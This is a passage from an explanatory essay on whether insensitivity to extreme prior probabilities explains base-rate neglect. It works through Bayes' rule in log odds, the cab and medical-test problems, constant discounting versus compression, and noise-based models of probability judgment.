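# Insensitivity to extreme prior probabilities, and whether it explains base-rate neglect

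## Priors, log odds and what it means to be insensitive to an extreme prior

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to a prior probability when combining it with new evidence. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. Psychologists call it a base rate when it is a frequency in a population, such as the share of patients who have a certain disease. Larry Phillips and Ward Edwards observed the error in 1966, but it drew little attention until Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named and demonstrated it in 1973. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, a survey of the field by the economist Daniel Benjamin (2018), lists findings of base-rate neglect among law students, school psychologists and a representative sample of 988 Germans.

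Many textbook examples involve a prior well below one half, such as a rare disease or a small cab company. So perhaps people mishandle mainly priors near 0 or 1, and a prior of 1% feels to them much like a prior of 10%. If so, insensitivity to extreme priors might explain a good part of base-rate neglect. Testing this idea requires a standard for how much a prior should affect a person's answer and a measure of how much it does.

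### The cab problem

The most familiar example comes from Kahneman and Tversky. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. A witness says that the cab was Green. The court tests the witness under similar conditions and finds that he or she identifies each colour correctly about 80% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was Green?

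In 100 such accidents, if each company has its proportional share, 15 cabs are Green and the witness correctly calls 12 of them Green. The other 85 are Blue, and the witness mistakes 17 of them for Green. The witness therefore reports a Green cab 29 times and is right 12 times, so the answer is 41%.

The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel put the problem to high-school graduates in a study published in 1980. According to Benjamin, only about 10% of them answered close to 41%. The most common answer, given by 36%, was 80%, the accuracy of the witness. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) report in *Base-Rate Neglect* that roughly 5% answered close to 15%, which ignores the witness's testimony.

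Bayes' rule, the theorem that fixes how a probability should change in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of something with probability p are p/(1−p), so a probability of 15% corresponds to odds of 15 to 85, or 0.18. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The posterior is the probability after the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here a report of "Green" has an 80% chance if the cab was Green and a 20% chance if it was Blue, so the ratio is 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.18 by 4 gives odds of 0.71, which is again a probability of 41%.

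Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log likelihood ratio + log prior odds

For the cab the sum is 1.4 − 1.7 = −0.3. On this scale a probability of 50% is at zero, 10% is at −2.2, 1% is at −4.6 and 0.1% is at −6.9, and 90%, 99% and 99.9% are the same distances above zero. Each tenfold drop in a small probability moves it about 2.3 further from zero, and certainty is infinitely far away in both directions.

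### The prior weight

A person who gives the prior too little weight behaves as if the prior odds were closer to even than they are. An exponent captures this:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × (prior odds)^d

The exponent d is the prior weight, and in log odds it multiplies the prior term. The formula is Bayes' rule when d = 1, and the prior has no effect when d = 0, because the prior odds become 1. In the cab problem, an answer of 80% corresponds to a d of 0, 41% to a d of 1, and about 59% to a d of 0.6. That is close to the average d that Benjamin found by pooling earlier experiments in which researchers told people all the relevant probabilities.

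The few people who answered 15% show a weakness of the formula. Solving for d from their answer gives about 1.8, as though they had greatly overweighted the base rate. A more natural reading is that they weighted the prior correctly and ignored the witness. The formula attributes every departure from Bayes' rule to the prior, so d is reliable only when people use the evidence correctly, and they often do not. For this reason the economist David Grether, whose 1980 experiments brought the subject into economics, used a model with one exponent on the prior odds and another on the likelihood ratio. An exponent below 1 on the likelihood ratio is called underinference.

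To separate the two exponents, a researcher has to be able to vary the prior and the evidence independently. In an urn experiment, the researcher tells people how likely each of two urns is and what mix of coloured chips each one holds, draws a few chips from one of them, and asks for the probability that the chips came from the first urn. People then have every number they need to apply Bayes' rule. When the two urns are equally likely, the prior odds are 1, so d has no effect and any error must come from how people used the chips.

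The cab problem has no such control. A respondent may also reasonably doubt whether a company's share of the cabs on the road is the right prior for accidents. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording so that 85% of the cab *accidents* involved Blue cabs, far fewer people neglected the figure.

A version of the urn task with spun coins shows how much the separation matters. In a 1992 study, Dale Griffin and Tversky told people that a coin was biased 60% toward either heads or tails, gave them a prior for the heads-biased coin, and reported the result of ten spins. Benjamin and colleagues reanalysed the median answers. With even priors and eight heads, the median probability given for the heads-biased coin was 80%, where Bayes' rule gives 92%, so people were treating a likelihood ratio of 11.4 as if it were 4.

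With a prior of 33% and the same eight heads, the median answer was 77%. Using the true likelihood ratio in the formula gives a d of 1.77, which would suggest that people overuse priors. Using 4, the ratio people seem to have applied, gives 0.26. With a prior of 67%, the true ratio makes d too low instead of too high. It gives −1.27, as if the prior counted against the hypothesis it favoured, while a ratio of 4 gives 0.24. An estimate of d that ignores underinference can therefore be off by more than 1, which is the difference between perfect use of the prior and complete neglect.

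Nobody can estimate d at a prior of exactly 50%, and estimates at priors close to 50% are fragile because they come from dividing by a number near zero. With a prior of 45%, moving an answer near the middle of the scale by one percentage point changes d by about 0.2. Researchers also interpret d differently. Benjamin uses the exponents only to describe how answers depart from Bayes' rule and expects them to change from problem to problem, whereas Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin build a theory on a fixed d, which they treat as part of a rule that people actually follow.

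### Two curves that look alike

Two people might both soften a prior before using it. One uses constant discounting, raising the prior odds to the power 0.6 whatever the prior is. The other uses linear compression, moving every prior 30% of the way toward 50%, so that a stated prior p becomes p′ = 0.7p + 0.15. The last column of the table gives the exponent d that would produce the same prior as linear compression.

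| Stated prior | Treated as, under constant d = 0.6 | Treated as, under linear compression | d implied by compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38% | 36% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 21% | 22% | 0.58 |
| 1% | 6% | 15.7% | 0.37 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 15.1% | 0.25 |

Both people overstate small priors and, symmetrically, understate large ones. The two are almost indistinguishable down to a prior of 10%, but differ below that. Under constant discounting, the person still distinguishes 1% from 0.1% quite well, treating them as 6% and 1.6%. Under compression, the person treats no prior as less than 15%, so the difference between 1% and 0.1% almost disappears, and d approaches zero as the prior becomes more extreme.

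Strictly, insensitivity to extreme priors means giving the prior less weight as it approaches 0 or 1. Only compression fits this definition. Under constant discounting, a person discounts the log odds of a 40% prior and a 1% prior by the same proportion. The shortfall is larger at 1% because the log odds are further from zero.

With 15% Green cabs, the cab problem cannot distinguish constant discounting from linear compression, because discounting at 0.6 gives an answer of 59% and compression gives 58%. If only 1% of the cabs are Green, Bayes' rule gives 4%, constant discounting 20% and compression 43%. Benjamin notes that researchers have run the problem with 99% Blue cabs and found the same basic result. But a person who answers 80% in both versions has a d of 0 in both, which is complete neglect and no evidence that the weight falls as the prior becomes more extreme. Only answers from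 people who make partial use of the prior can distinguish the curves, and only when the prior is extreme.

Both curves resemble ones used elsewhere in psychology. The compression formula is a simple case of one that *Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2025) applies to economic decisions in general. In that formula, the average decision is a mixture of the best decision and some default, with more weight on the default when people are less sure what is best. Here the default is 50% and its weight is 30%.

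Constant discounting belongs to a family known as "linear in log odds", which Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney proposed for distorted probabilities of many kinds. The abstract of *The bounded log-odds model of frequency and probability distortion* (2019) describes this as the typical form of the distortion in decisions and in perceptual and motor tasks, and adds that experimenters can shift both its slope and its intercept. *Dissecting Bayes*, which tests how people judge probabilities from a sample of points, gives the formula as

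log odds of the judged probability = γ × log odds of the true probability + (1−γ) × log odds of p₀

where γ is the slope and p₀ is the one probability that people leave unchanged. If p₀ is 50% the last term vanishes, and γ applied to a prior is the same thing as d.

If p₀ lies elsewhere, the measured d varies with the prior even though the slope is constant. With a slope of 0.6 and a p₀ of one third, the implied d falls from 0.73 at a prior of 10% to 0.66 at 1%, which looks like mild insensitivity to extreme priors. But d rises from 0.47 at a prior of 90% to 0.54 at 99%. If an experiment used only low priors, an off-centre p₀ could therefore be mistaken for insensitivity to extreme priors. Testing priors at both ends would help distinguish the two.

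Nor are falling and constant weights the only possibilities. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation*, analyse what happens when people hold a probability in mind imprecisely and then make the best estimate they can. They separate two distortions, both of which raise small probabilities and lower large ones. One is a pull toward the middle that is strongest at 0 and 1, much like linear compression. The other vanishes at 0 and 1. When the mind stores probabilities as log odds with a little noise of size σ, its amount is

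2σ²p(1−p)(1−2p)

For a very small p, this is about 2σ² times p, which in log odds is a fixed step of 2σ² toward zero. The more extreme the prior, the smaller that step is relative to the prior's log odds, so the implied d rises back toward 1. People's tendency to overstate small probabilities is therefore compatible with a d that falls, stays constant or rises as the prior becomes more extreme.

### Why log odds is the scale for judging updating

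On the ordinary probability scale, the three cases are hard to tell apart, and comparing errors in percentage points can mislead. Suppose one person treats a prior of 1% as 6% and another treats a prior of 50% as 55%. Each is off by five points. If both then see strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 99, the first person should end at 50% but ends at 86%, while the second should end at 99% and ends at 99.2%. The conclusion depends on the factor by which each person has changed the prior odds, which is about 6 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

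Multiplying the odds by a given factor always moves the log odds by the same amount. Bayes' rule is a sum on this scale, so an error in the prior produces an error of the same size in the posterior, whatever the evidence was and wherever the prior started. That makes log odds the natural scale for scoring an answer against Bayes' rule. This doesn't imply that people think in log odds, and d can be well defined even for someone who has never heard of them.

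A drawback of the log-odds scale is that it magnifies small differences between probabilities near 0% or 100%. If the evidence is worthless and the prior is 0.1%, the correct answer is 0.1%. Someone who knows this but can answer only in whole percentages might enter 1%, which gives a d of 0.67. A coarse answer scale can therefore produce a weight that falls as the prior becomes more extreme, even when the person reasons correctly.

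### "Diminishing sensitivity" in two senses

In research on risky choice, the term "diminishing sensitivity" sounds like insensitivity to extreme priors but means something close to the reverse. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, use it for the principle that a change in probability matters less the further it lies from impossibility or certainty. Raising the chance of winning a prize from 0 to 0.1, or from 0.9 to 1, affects people more than raising it from 0.3 to 0.4. Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, likewise start from the special impact of an event that turns impossibility into possibility. More recently, Enke and colleagues describe decisions as less sensitive further away from natural boundaries such as probabilities of zero and one.

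The constant-discount curve has this property. When the stated prior goes from 1% to 2%, the prior the person uses rises by almost three points, from 6% to nearly 9%. When the stated prior goes from 50% to 51%, it rises by only 0.6 of a point. Yet the person also underreacts at the low end, because going from 1% to 2% doubles the stated odds but raises the person's odds by only about half. The curve is steep near the ends when measured in percentage points, but too flat there when measured in log odds.

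Linear compression lacks "diminishing sensitivity" in the risky-choice sense, because a one-point change in the prior moves the compressed prior by 0.7 of a point everywhere, including near the ends. Yet it is insensitive to extreme priors, since going from 1% to 2% raises the compressed odds by only 5%. Constant discounting does have diminishing sensitivity in that sense, but it is not especially insensitive to extreme priors.

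There are other reasons to be cautious about applying results from risky choice here. Tversky and Kahneman measured how much a probability counts in a decision about money, and someone who gives a 1% chance of a prize the weight of a 6% chance may still know that it is 1%. They also observed that behaviour is erratic near 0 and 1, and that people sometimes greatly overweight very small probabilities and sometimes ignore them. A person who rounds a prior of 1% down to zero has a d above 1, which is the opposite of base-rate neglect.

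Benjamin's survey also contains the phrase "diminishing sensitivity" in the opposite sense, meaning that judgments are flat at the extremes. Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond proposed "sampling-distribution-tails diminishing sensitivity" as a label for the tendency to regard unlikely outcomes as similar to one another. In data that Kahneman and Tversky collected, people judged how often a sample of 100 would contain various percentages of heads. The true probability falls from 0.73 for the band from 45% to 55% heads, to 0.14 for the next band down, to 0.001 for the one after that. The median estimates were 0.22, 0.15 and 0.10. Some of this flatness may come from the question, since people asked to divide probability among many bands tend to spread it evenly.

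## The view that people discount every prior by the same factor

Constant discounting, in which d is the same for every prior, is the simplest account of base-rate neglect. Benjamin and colleagues have worked it out most fully. In their model, people read new evidence correctly, and their only error is to discount the prior. With more than two hypotheses, people raise each prior probability to the power d, multiply the result by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and rescale the products to add up to 1.

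On this view, the discount applies to any belief a person holds when new evidence arrives, whether the belief came from a population statistic, a hunch or something the person learned a minute earlier. Some evidence supports applying it this broadly. In experiments where people see several samples and state a probability after each one, most of the priors are their own previous answers. People underweight those too, though less severely. In Benjamin's pooled data, the average d is about 0.9 in these experiments, compared with 0.6 in experiments where people see a single sample.

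### The medical test

Benjamin and colleagues adapt an example from David Eddy's work on medical diagnosis. Five percent of the people taking a test have a disease. The test is positive for 90% of those who have the disease and negative for 90% of those who don't. Among 1,000 people, 45 of the 50 sick people test positive, as do 95 of the 950 healthy people. A positive result therefore means a 32% chance of disease (45 out of 140), and a negative result means a 0.6% chance (5 out of 860).

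A person with a d of 0.6 treats the 5% prior as if it were 15%. The table compares that person with a Bayesian and with someone who ignores the prior completely.

| | Bayes (d = 1) | d = 0.6 | d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disease after a positive result | 32% | 61% | 90% |
| Chance of disease after a negative result | 0.6% | 1.9% | 10% |
| Average squared movement | 0.012 | 0.044 | 0.103 |
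| Average uncertainty left | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.090 |

Textbooks focus on the positive result, which makes people who neglect the prior too sure of the wrong conclusion. But 86% of results are negative, and after those the same people are not sure enough of the right conclusion. Someone with a d of 0.6 ends up 98.1% sure of being healthy when 99.4% would be right.

The last two rows average over both results, using measures from Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin. Movement is the square of the change in probability. Uncertainty is p(1−p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at certainty. Before the test, it is 0.048. For a Bayesian, the average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. At a d of 0.6, beliefs move almost four times as much as they should, yet the test leaves the person slightly less certain on average than before. Augenblick and Rabin show that too much movement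 and too little certainty go together whenever someone discounts a correct prior, because the person uses all of the new information but only part of the old, and so uses less information than a Bayesian.

### Large errors at extreme priors without special insensitivity

Suppose the same test comes back positive for people from groups in which the disease is more or less common.

| Prior | Bayes | d = 0.6 | Odds too high by a factor of |
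|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79% | 84% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 50% | 71% | 2.4 |
| 1% | 8% | 36% | 6.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 12.5% | 15.8 |

The shortfall in log odds is (1−d) times the prior's log odds, so it grows from 0.3 in the top row to 2.8 in the bottom row even though d is 0.6 in every row. Large errors at extreme priors therefore cannot by themselves show that d falls as priors become more extreme.

The view that people discount every prior by the same factor would be wrong if people who partly use moderate priors gave nearly the same answer for a prior of 0.1% as for a prior of 1%.

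### Losing confidence after supporting evidence

In the first table, someone who ignores the prior raises their estimate of the chance of disease from 5% to 10% after a negative test. A Bayesian's estimate can never rise after evidence against disease.

Write O for the prior odds of the hypothesis a person favours. The posterior odds are the likelihood ratio times O^d, which is smaller than O whenever

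likelihood ratio < O^(1−d)

So for any d below 1 and any belief above 50%, some supporting evidence is weak enough to lower confidence. With a d of 0.6 and a prior of 95%, evidence lowers confidence if its likelihood ratio is below 3.2. This threshold rises to 6.3 at a prior of 99% and 15.8 at 99.9%. The medical test has a likelihood ratio of 9, so at a prior of 95% it would lower confidence only if d were below about 0.25.

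The main evidence for this view, apart from some of Griffin and Tversky's coin data, is a problem from Bar-Hillel (1980), *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*. Eight of ten urns hold 75% blue beads and 25% red ones, and the other two hold the reverse. Four beads are drawn from a randomly chosen urn, and three are blue. The prior odds that the urn is mostly blue are 4 and the likelihood ratio is 9, so the correct probability is 97%. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the most common answer was 75%, which 14 of 54 people gave. That is below the prior probability of 80%.

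Discounting the prior can't produce the answer of 75% by itself, because even a d of 0 leaves odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. The 14 people must also have underweighted the beads. If they ignored the prior completely, an exponent of 0.5 on the likelihood ratio gives 75%. That is close to the 0.57 implied when people in the coin task treated a ratio of 11.4 as 4. If their d was 0.6, the exponent would have to be about 0.12 to give the same answer, which is implausibly low. The answer fits complete neglect better than partial discounting. But the 14 people may not have calculated at all, since 75% is the share of blue beads both in the favoured urns and in the sample. Because Bar-Hillel reported only the most common answer, we can't tell how many of the other 40 people lost confidence.

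Discounting explains an earlier result of the same kind even less well. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, gave 29 people a cab problem in which two witnesses, one 80% accurate and the other 70%, both said the cab was Green. Twenty-four answered 75%, the average of 80% and 70%. With only the 80% witness, the usual answer was 80%, so adding a second supporting witness lowered it. Ignoring the base rate and combining the two testimonies correctly gives 90%.

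If the effect is real, it matters for persuasion. Benjamin and colleagues consider a persuader who can reveal or hide a finding but cannot fake one. A Bayesian audience treats silence as a bad sign, which pushes the persuader to reveal good news. If the audience discounts its prior, the persuader may do better to hide even good news. Suppose good news is twice as likely when the product is good as when it is bad, and d is 0.6. Once the audience is at least 85% sure that the product is good, good news would not raise its confidence, and the persuader can do best by saying nothing.

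### Beliefs that never settle

To cover a series of signals, Benjamin and colleagues assume that the posterior after one signal becomes the prior for the next. Let e₁ be the log likelihood ratio of the first signal, e₂ that of the second, and so on. After one signal the log odds are e₁ plus d times the log prior odds. When the second signal arrives, the person multiplies that whole sum by d and adds e₂. After t signals,

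log odds = e_t + d·e_(t−1) + d²·e_(t−2) + … + d^t · log prior odds

If d is 0.6, the newest signal has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.6, then 0.36, 0.22 and 0.13. The weights never add up to more than 1/(1−d), which is 2.5. However much evidence arrives, the person's belief rests on the equivalent of at most two and a half signals, and the weight of the original prior shrinks toward zero.

Suppose a coin favours either heads or tails by 60% to 40%, with each equally likely at the start, and someone updates their belief after every spin. After five heads followed by five tails, a Bayesian is back at 50%, but a person who multiplies their prior log odds by a d of 0.6 at each update is 70% sure that the coin favours tails. Even an endless run of heads could not make that person more than 73% sure that it favours heads. If the coin does favour heads, a Bayesian will typically be more than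 99.9% sure after 100 spins, while the other person's log odds keep fluctuating around a value that corresponds to 55%. A d of 0.9 raises the maximum from 73% to 98%, but the belief still never converges.

Discounting priors can look like other errors, such as believing in winning streaks. Someone who discounts priors and thinks a sports team has a fixed but unknown ability will also expect more of the team after each win and less after each loss. Benjamin and colleagues suggest telling the two apart by asking, after a run of wins, how the team will do at the end of the season. The believer in streaks expects the current one to have ended by then, whereas the person who discounts priors thinks the team is permanently better.

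The ceiling can also make people waste money. A person who wants to be 80% sure before acting, and who pays for each spin of the coin, will keep paying and never act. Cheaper information can make this worse, because people may then hold out for more certainty than they can reach. This result also assumes that people expect to process future evidence correctly, and Benjamin and colleagues know of no evidence on whether people expect this.

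### How people group hypotheses and evidence

Under constant discounting, unlike under Bayes' rule, a person's estimate of the chance of having a disease depends on whether they think of it as one condition or several, because the exponent raises small probabilities proportionally more than large ones. After a positive test for the 5% disease, with a d of 0.6, a person who considers only "sick" and "healthy" would put the chance of being sick at 61%. If the disease has two equally common forms and the person considers each separately, the total rises to 67%, and with ten forms it is 79%.

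Benjamin and colleagues regard this as inconvenient but realistic. People do judge an event more probable when someone lists its parts. In a study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, people gave a probability of 0.22 to a car failing to start for some reason other than the battery, the fuel system or the engine. When the researchers listed what those other reasons might be, the total was 0.44. But the participants were not updating on new evidence, so the study shows only that people are sensitive to grouping, not whether discounted priors are the cause.

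The model's prediction also depends on how the evidence is grouped. If the person watching the coin sees ten heads all at once, the model gives a 98% probability that the coin is the heads-biased one, but it gives 73% if the heads arrive one by one. Shu and Wu found that people reached different final beliefs when they updated after each of ten signals than when they updated after groups of two or five, which counts against the idea that people pool everything they have seen. Because grouping matters, the model makes no definite prediction until someone specifies when a person updates, and Benjamin and colleagues say that no one has directly tested their assumption about this.

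Worthless evidence raises the same problem, since on this view updating should shrink the prior even when the evidence is uninformative. Kahneman and Tversky told some people that a group of engineers and lawyers was 70% engineers, and told others that it was 30% engineers. They then asked how likely a randomly chosen member was to be an engineer. Given no description of the person, people answered 70% and 30%, respectively. Given a description that fitted engineers and lawyers equally well, the median answer was 50% in both groups.

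Later results are mixed. Troutman and Shanteau drew beads from one of two boxes and found that people's beliefs about which box it was became more moderate after uninformative draws, and even after they saw an empty cup. LaBella and Koehler ran a similar experiment without the empty cup and found that beliefs did not change after beads of a colour equally common in both boxes, and became more extreme after two beads, one favouring each box.

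### A discount that changes from task to task

Bar-Hillel wrote five problems with the same numbers as the cab problem but different stories. In one, motor B has caused 15% of a pumping station's past breakdowns and motor A the rest. A device that is right four times in five identifies B as the cause of a new breakdown. The median answer was 40%, close to the Bayesian answer of 41%. Across the five stories, the medians ranged from 38% to 75%, implying values of d from 1.1 down to 0.2. In the original cab problem, the median was 80%, which implies a d of 0.

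Bar-Hillel argues that such differences arise because people let the information that seems more relevant dominate, and combine two items only when they seem equally relevant. A motor's own record of breakdowns seems more relevant to the case being judged than the colours of a city's cabs do.

The order of the information can matter too. Benjamin and colleagues cite an experiment by Krosnick, Li and Lehman using the engineers and lawyers problem. When the base rate came before the description, the average answer was 53% whether engineers made up 70% or 30% of the group, so d was 0. When the description came first, the averages were 57% and 39%, so d was about 0.4. An older review had found no consistent effect of order.

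None of this refutes constant discounting, because the exponent d could depend on the story and still be the same for every prior within that story. But an estimate of d from one story may not apply to another. Comparing a study of rare diseases with a study of evenly matched urns also cannot show whether d falls at extreme priors, because the tasks differ in much more than the prior.

### A second base rate

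Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, argues that a single parameter hides a separate error. Suppose one symptom occurs 24 times and a disease follows 18 times, while another occurs 8 times and the disease follows 6 times. Both predict the disease equally well, at 75%. Someone who notices only how often symptom and disease occur together will think the common symptom three times as strong. Avoiding this mistake means dividing by how often the symptom, or "cue", occurs. Shavit gives this correction its own weight, alongside the weight on how common the outcome is:

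judged strength = log P(cue given outcome) + w₁ · log P(outcome) − w₂ · log P(cue)

apart from an overall scale factor. Here w₁ plays the part of d, and a w₂ below 1 makes common cues look too predictive. Researchers on learning have documented such an effect since about 1980. In a 2011 experiment by Vadillo and colleagues, the outcome followed a frequent cue 59% of the time and a rare cue 81% of the time, yet the people who saw the frequent cue gave the higher predictions. Shavit calls the model of Benjamin and colleagues the "one-knob picture", and calculates that an analysis which leaves out the frequency of the cue can make a perfectly accurate learner look like someone who severely neglects the prior.

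The objection is weaker for the problems discussed so far. When a person compares two hypotheses on the same evidence, as with two urns or two cab companies, the frequency of that evidence cancels out of the odds. The second weight matters mainly when people learn from experience and rate how well a cue predicts an outcome. Shavit has designed an experiment, not yet run, that varies the frequency of the cue, the frequency of the outcome and the strength of the link between them, to see whether one shared weight fits people's ratings as well as two.

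## The view that mental noise pulls extreme probabilities toward the middle

Constant discounting describes how much people underweight a prior, but it does not explain why the weight is below 1 or why it changes when the same numbers come with a different story. Some psychologists and economists attribute both facts to mental noise. They argue that people never grasp a probability exactly, and that either the noise itself or a sensible correction for it moves extreme values toward the middle. On this view, base-rate neglect is one case of a much wider pattern that also includes underinference, distorted weighting of probabilities in gambles, and forecasts that overestimate the chance of rare events.

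The view is attractive mainly because one cause might explain so much. But "noise" covers several mechanisms, and they would have different effects on a prior of 1% or 0.1%.

### Noise on log odds

Suppose that a person who is told a prior registers its log odds with a random error. Write ℓ for the true log odds and r for what the person registers, so that r is ℓ plus an error with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². The person also has a rough idea of which priors are common: their log odds centre on zero, which is a probability of 50%, and have a variance of τ². If the priors and the errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate of ℓ is

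estimate = τ²/(τ² + σ²) × r

The fraction is the share of the variation in readings that comes from real differences between priors. The rest is error, so the person does best to shrink each reading by multiplying it by the fraction. Since r equals ℓ on average, the average estimate is the fraction times ℓ. The fraction is therefore d.

If τ² is 2.25 and σ² is 1.5, d is 2.25/3.75, or 0.6. With these values, about two thirds of the priors the person expects to meet lie between 18% and 82%. A stated 1% registers as between 0.3% and 3.3% about two thirds of the time. Someone who registers exactly 1% should infer that the true prior is probably higher, because higher priors are more common, and estimate it at about 6%. This correction reduces the average squared error in log odds from 1.5 to 0.9.

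Constant discounting then looks more like the best response to imprecision than a mistake. The derivation also suggests why d varies between tasks, since a harder problem means a larger σ² and a smaller d. It yields the new prediction that d should rise when people are used to a wider range of priors, because a larger τ² makes extreme readings more believable. But the fraction does not depend on ℓ, so this kind of noise produces no special insensitivity to extreme priors. If the priors people expect centre on a probability other than 50%, the result is the linear-in-log-odds rule of Zhang and Maloney, with p₀ at that centre.

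This view's weak point is the source of the noise. In an urn experiment, the prior is printed on the screen, and hardly anyone misreads 1% as 3%, so the noise would have to lie in a person's sense of what 1% implies. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they have to infer σ² from the same answers the model is supposed to explain.

### Noise in counting cases

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, treat a probability judgment as a count. To judge how likely an event is, a person searches a memory of past episodes, each of which carries a mark for whether the event occurred. The person misreads each mark with a small probability, called ε here. If the event's true frequency is P, the average estimate is

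P(1 − ε) + (1 − P)ε = (1 − 2ε)P + ε

This is linear compression, and an ε of 15% gives the compression curve used earlier. Suppose that ten of 1,000 episodes contain the event. The person correctly counts eight or nine of them but also mistakenly counts about 149 of the other 990, so their estimate is nearly 16%. If only one episode contained the event, the estimate would still be about 15%. The errors don't cancel because, when an event is rare, a person has far more chances to count an episode without it than to miss an episode with it.

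The best evidence for this model comes from sums in which the errors should cancel. For any two events, P(A) + P(B) equals P(A and B) + P(A or B). Each of the four estimates contains one ε, with two on each side, so people's average estimates should obey this law even though each one is biased. Costello and Watts found that the estimates came very close to obeying it in data from two experiments. If people used a separate rule of thumb for each judgment, their estimates would not be expected to satisfy the law. The model also explains why people judge an event more probable when someone lists its parts, since judging n parts separately adds ε n times instead of once.

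However, Costello and Watts stress that their model covers only simple probabilities and does not involve priors, conditional probabilities or Bayes' theorem. Using it to explain base-rate neglect extends their work, and their experiments do not directly support that extension.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) arrive at the same kind of line from a different starting point in *The Bayesian Sampler*. In their model, a person recalls or imagines a small number of cases, N, and finds that M of them contain the event. Because N is small, the person does not simply answer M/N. As *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* sets out, the estimate is

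(M + β)/(N + 2β)

where β reflects an expectation, held before any sampling, that a wide range of probabilities is possible. A β of 1 treats every probability as equally likely at the start. With that value and five samples, the average estimate is about 0.71p + 0.14. If the prior is 1%, five samples contain no instance of the event 95% of the time, and the person then answers one in seven, or 14%. If the prior is 0.1%, the same thing happens 99.5% of the time. Five samples can hardly distinguish the two.

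Taking more samples weakens the compression but doesn't remove it. With 100 samples, d is 0.96 at a prior of 10%, 0.85 at 1% and 0.65 at 0.1%. The model therefore predicts that even people who think hard will be insensitive to extreme priors, though their insensitivity starts at more extreme values.

The bias in this model comes from the correction, not the sampling, since the uncorrected estimate, M/N, is right on average. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) extends the model to response times and confidence. Without the correction, the extended model fails to reproduce people's avoidance of extreme probabilities. The correction is useful because people who relied on their samples alone would occasionally give extreme answers, as the review *Noise in Cognition* (2025) points out.

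For simple events, the sampling model and the misreading model make the same predictions on average. Their predictions differ for conditional probabilities, which matters here because a posterior is a conditional probability. In two experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that the sampling model fitted people's average judgments better.

### A log-odds scale with limits

Zhang and Maloney's linear rule keeps d constant when p₀ is 50%. The later bounded version can change d near the ends of the probability scale. According to *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, the bounded version assumes that people represent a probability by its log odds on a noisy internal scale with a limited range.

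If the limits are −3 and 3 (probabilities of about 5% and 95%) and the slope is still 0.6, a prior of 10% counts as 21%, just as under constant discounting. But priors of 1% and 0.1% both count as 14%, because both lie beyond the limit. The same person follows constant discounting for moderate priors and something close to linear compression for extreme ones. An experiment that used only priors between 10% and 90% could not detect this change.

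### The same shape in gambles

In prospect theory, the probability weighting function describes how much each chance of winning counts when people value a gamble. Small chances count for too much and large ones for too little, which looks like compression. In a perceptual task in *Dissecting Bayes*, people judged probabilities from a sample of points and overestimated small and medium ones, much as people do in risky choice.

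In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) tested whether these patterns have a common cause. In one experiment, 500 people valued lotteries that offered a 1% to 99% chance of winning $15 to $25. After each answer, participants rated how certain they were that the lottery's value to them was within 50 cents of the amount they had stated. Cognitive uncertainty is 100% minus this rating. When it was zero, a lottery's stated value, as a percentage of the prize, rose by 0.73 points for each extra percentage point of probability. When it was 50%, the value rose by only 0.40 points. The median answer given with zero cognitive uncertainty showed essentially no probability weighting.

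This is good evidence that noise or difficulty contributes to the weighting function, but weaker evidence about priors, because weighting concerns how people use a belief in a decision, not how they form one. People who value a lottery may also be unsure how much they dislike risk, a doubt that doesn't arise in an urn problem. Enke and Graeber estimate that the answers of people who are unsure move toward about 40% of the prize when they value lotteries, but toward 52% when they state beliefs. They also note that people who learn the chances from experience often show the opposite of probability weighting, which cognitive uncertainty may not explain.

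### Doubt and the weight on base rates

The second main experiment in *Cognitive Uncertainty* dealt directly with base rates. Another 500 people saw two bags, each containing 100 red and blue balls. The computer chose a bag by drawing one of 100 cards, and the number of cards marked "bag A" set the base rate at 1%, 5%, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90%, 95% or 99%. One bag held 65, 75 or 90 red balls, and the other held the same number of blue ones. After seeing one, three or five balls drawn from the chosen bag, people stated the probability that it was bag A. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning $10.

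Participants then said how certain they were that the best possible answer lay within one percentage point of their own. They reported at least some doubt for 93% of their answers. These reports appear to reflect real uncertainty, because when people saw the same problem twice, their two levels of doubt correlated at 0.68. Their two answers also tended to differ more when they reported more doubt, though this correlation was only 0.30.

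People responded less to the base rate when they reported more doubt. The prior weight d was 0.69 when they reported no doubt and 0.43 at 50% doubt. The exponent on the likelihood ratio also fell, from 0.37 to about 0.27. The noise account predicts that both will fall together, because in the model Enke and Graeber use, noise pulls the final answer, not just the prior, toward a default. They conclude that base-rate neglect, underinference and extreme-belief aversion (the reluctance to hold or state beliefs near certainty) are at least partly the same phenomenon.

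Reported doubt explains only part of the shortfall. People who reported no doubt still had a d of 0.69, so most of the shortfall at 50% doubt was already there at zero doubt. Those people may have had mental noise they didn't notice, or they may have confidently followed a wrong rule. The regression also fits a single d to all base rates from 1% to 99%, so it cannot show whether d falls as base rates approach either extreme.

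### Whether the noise causes the flattening

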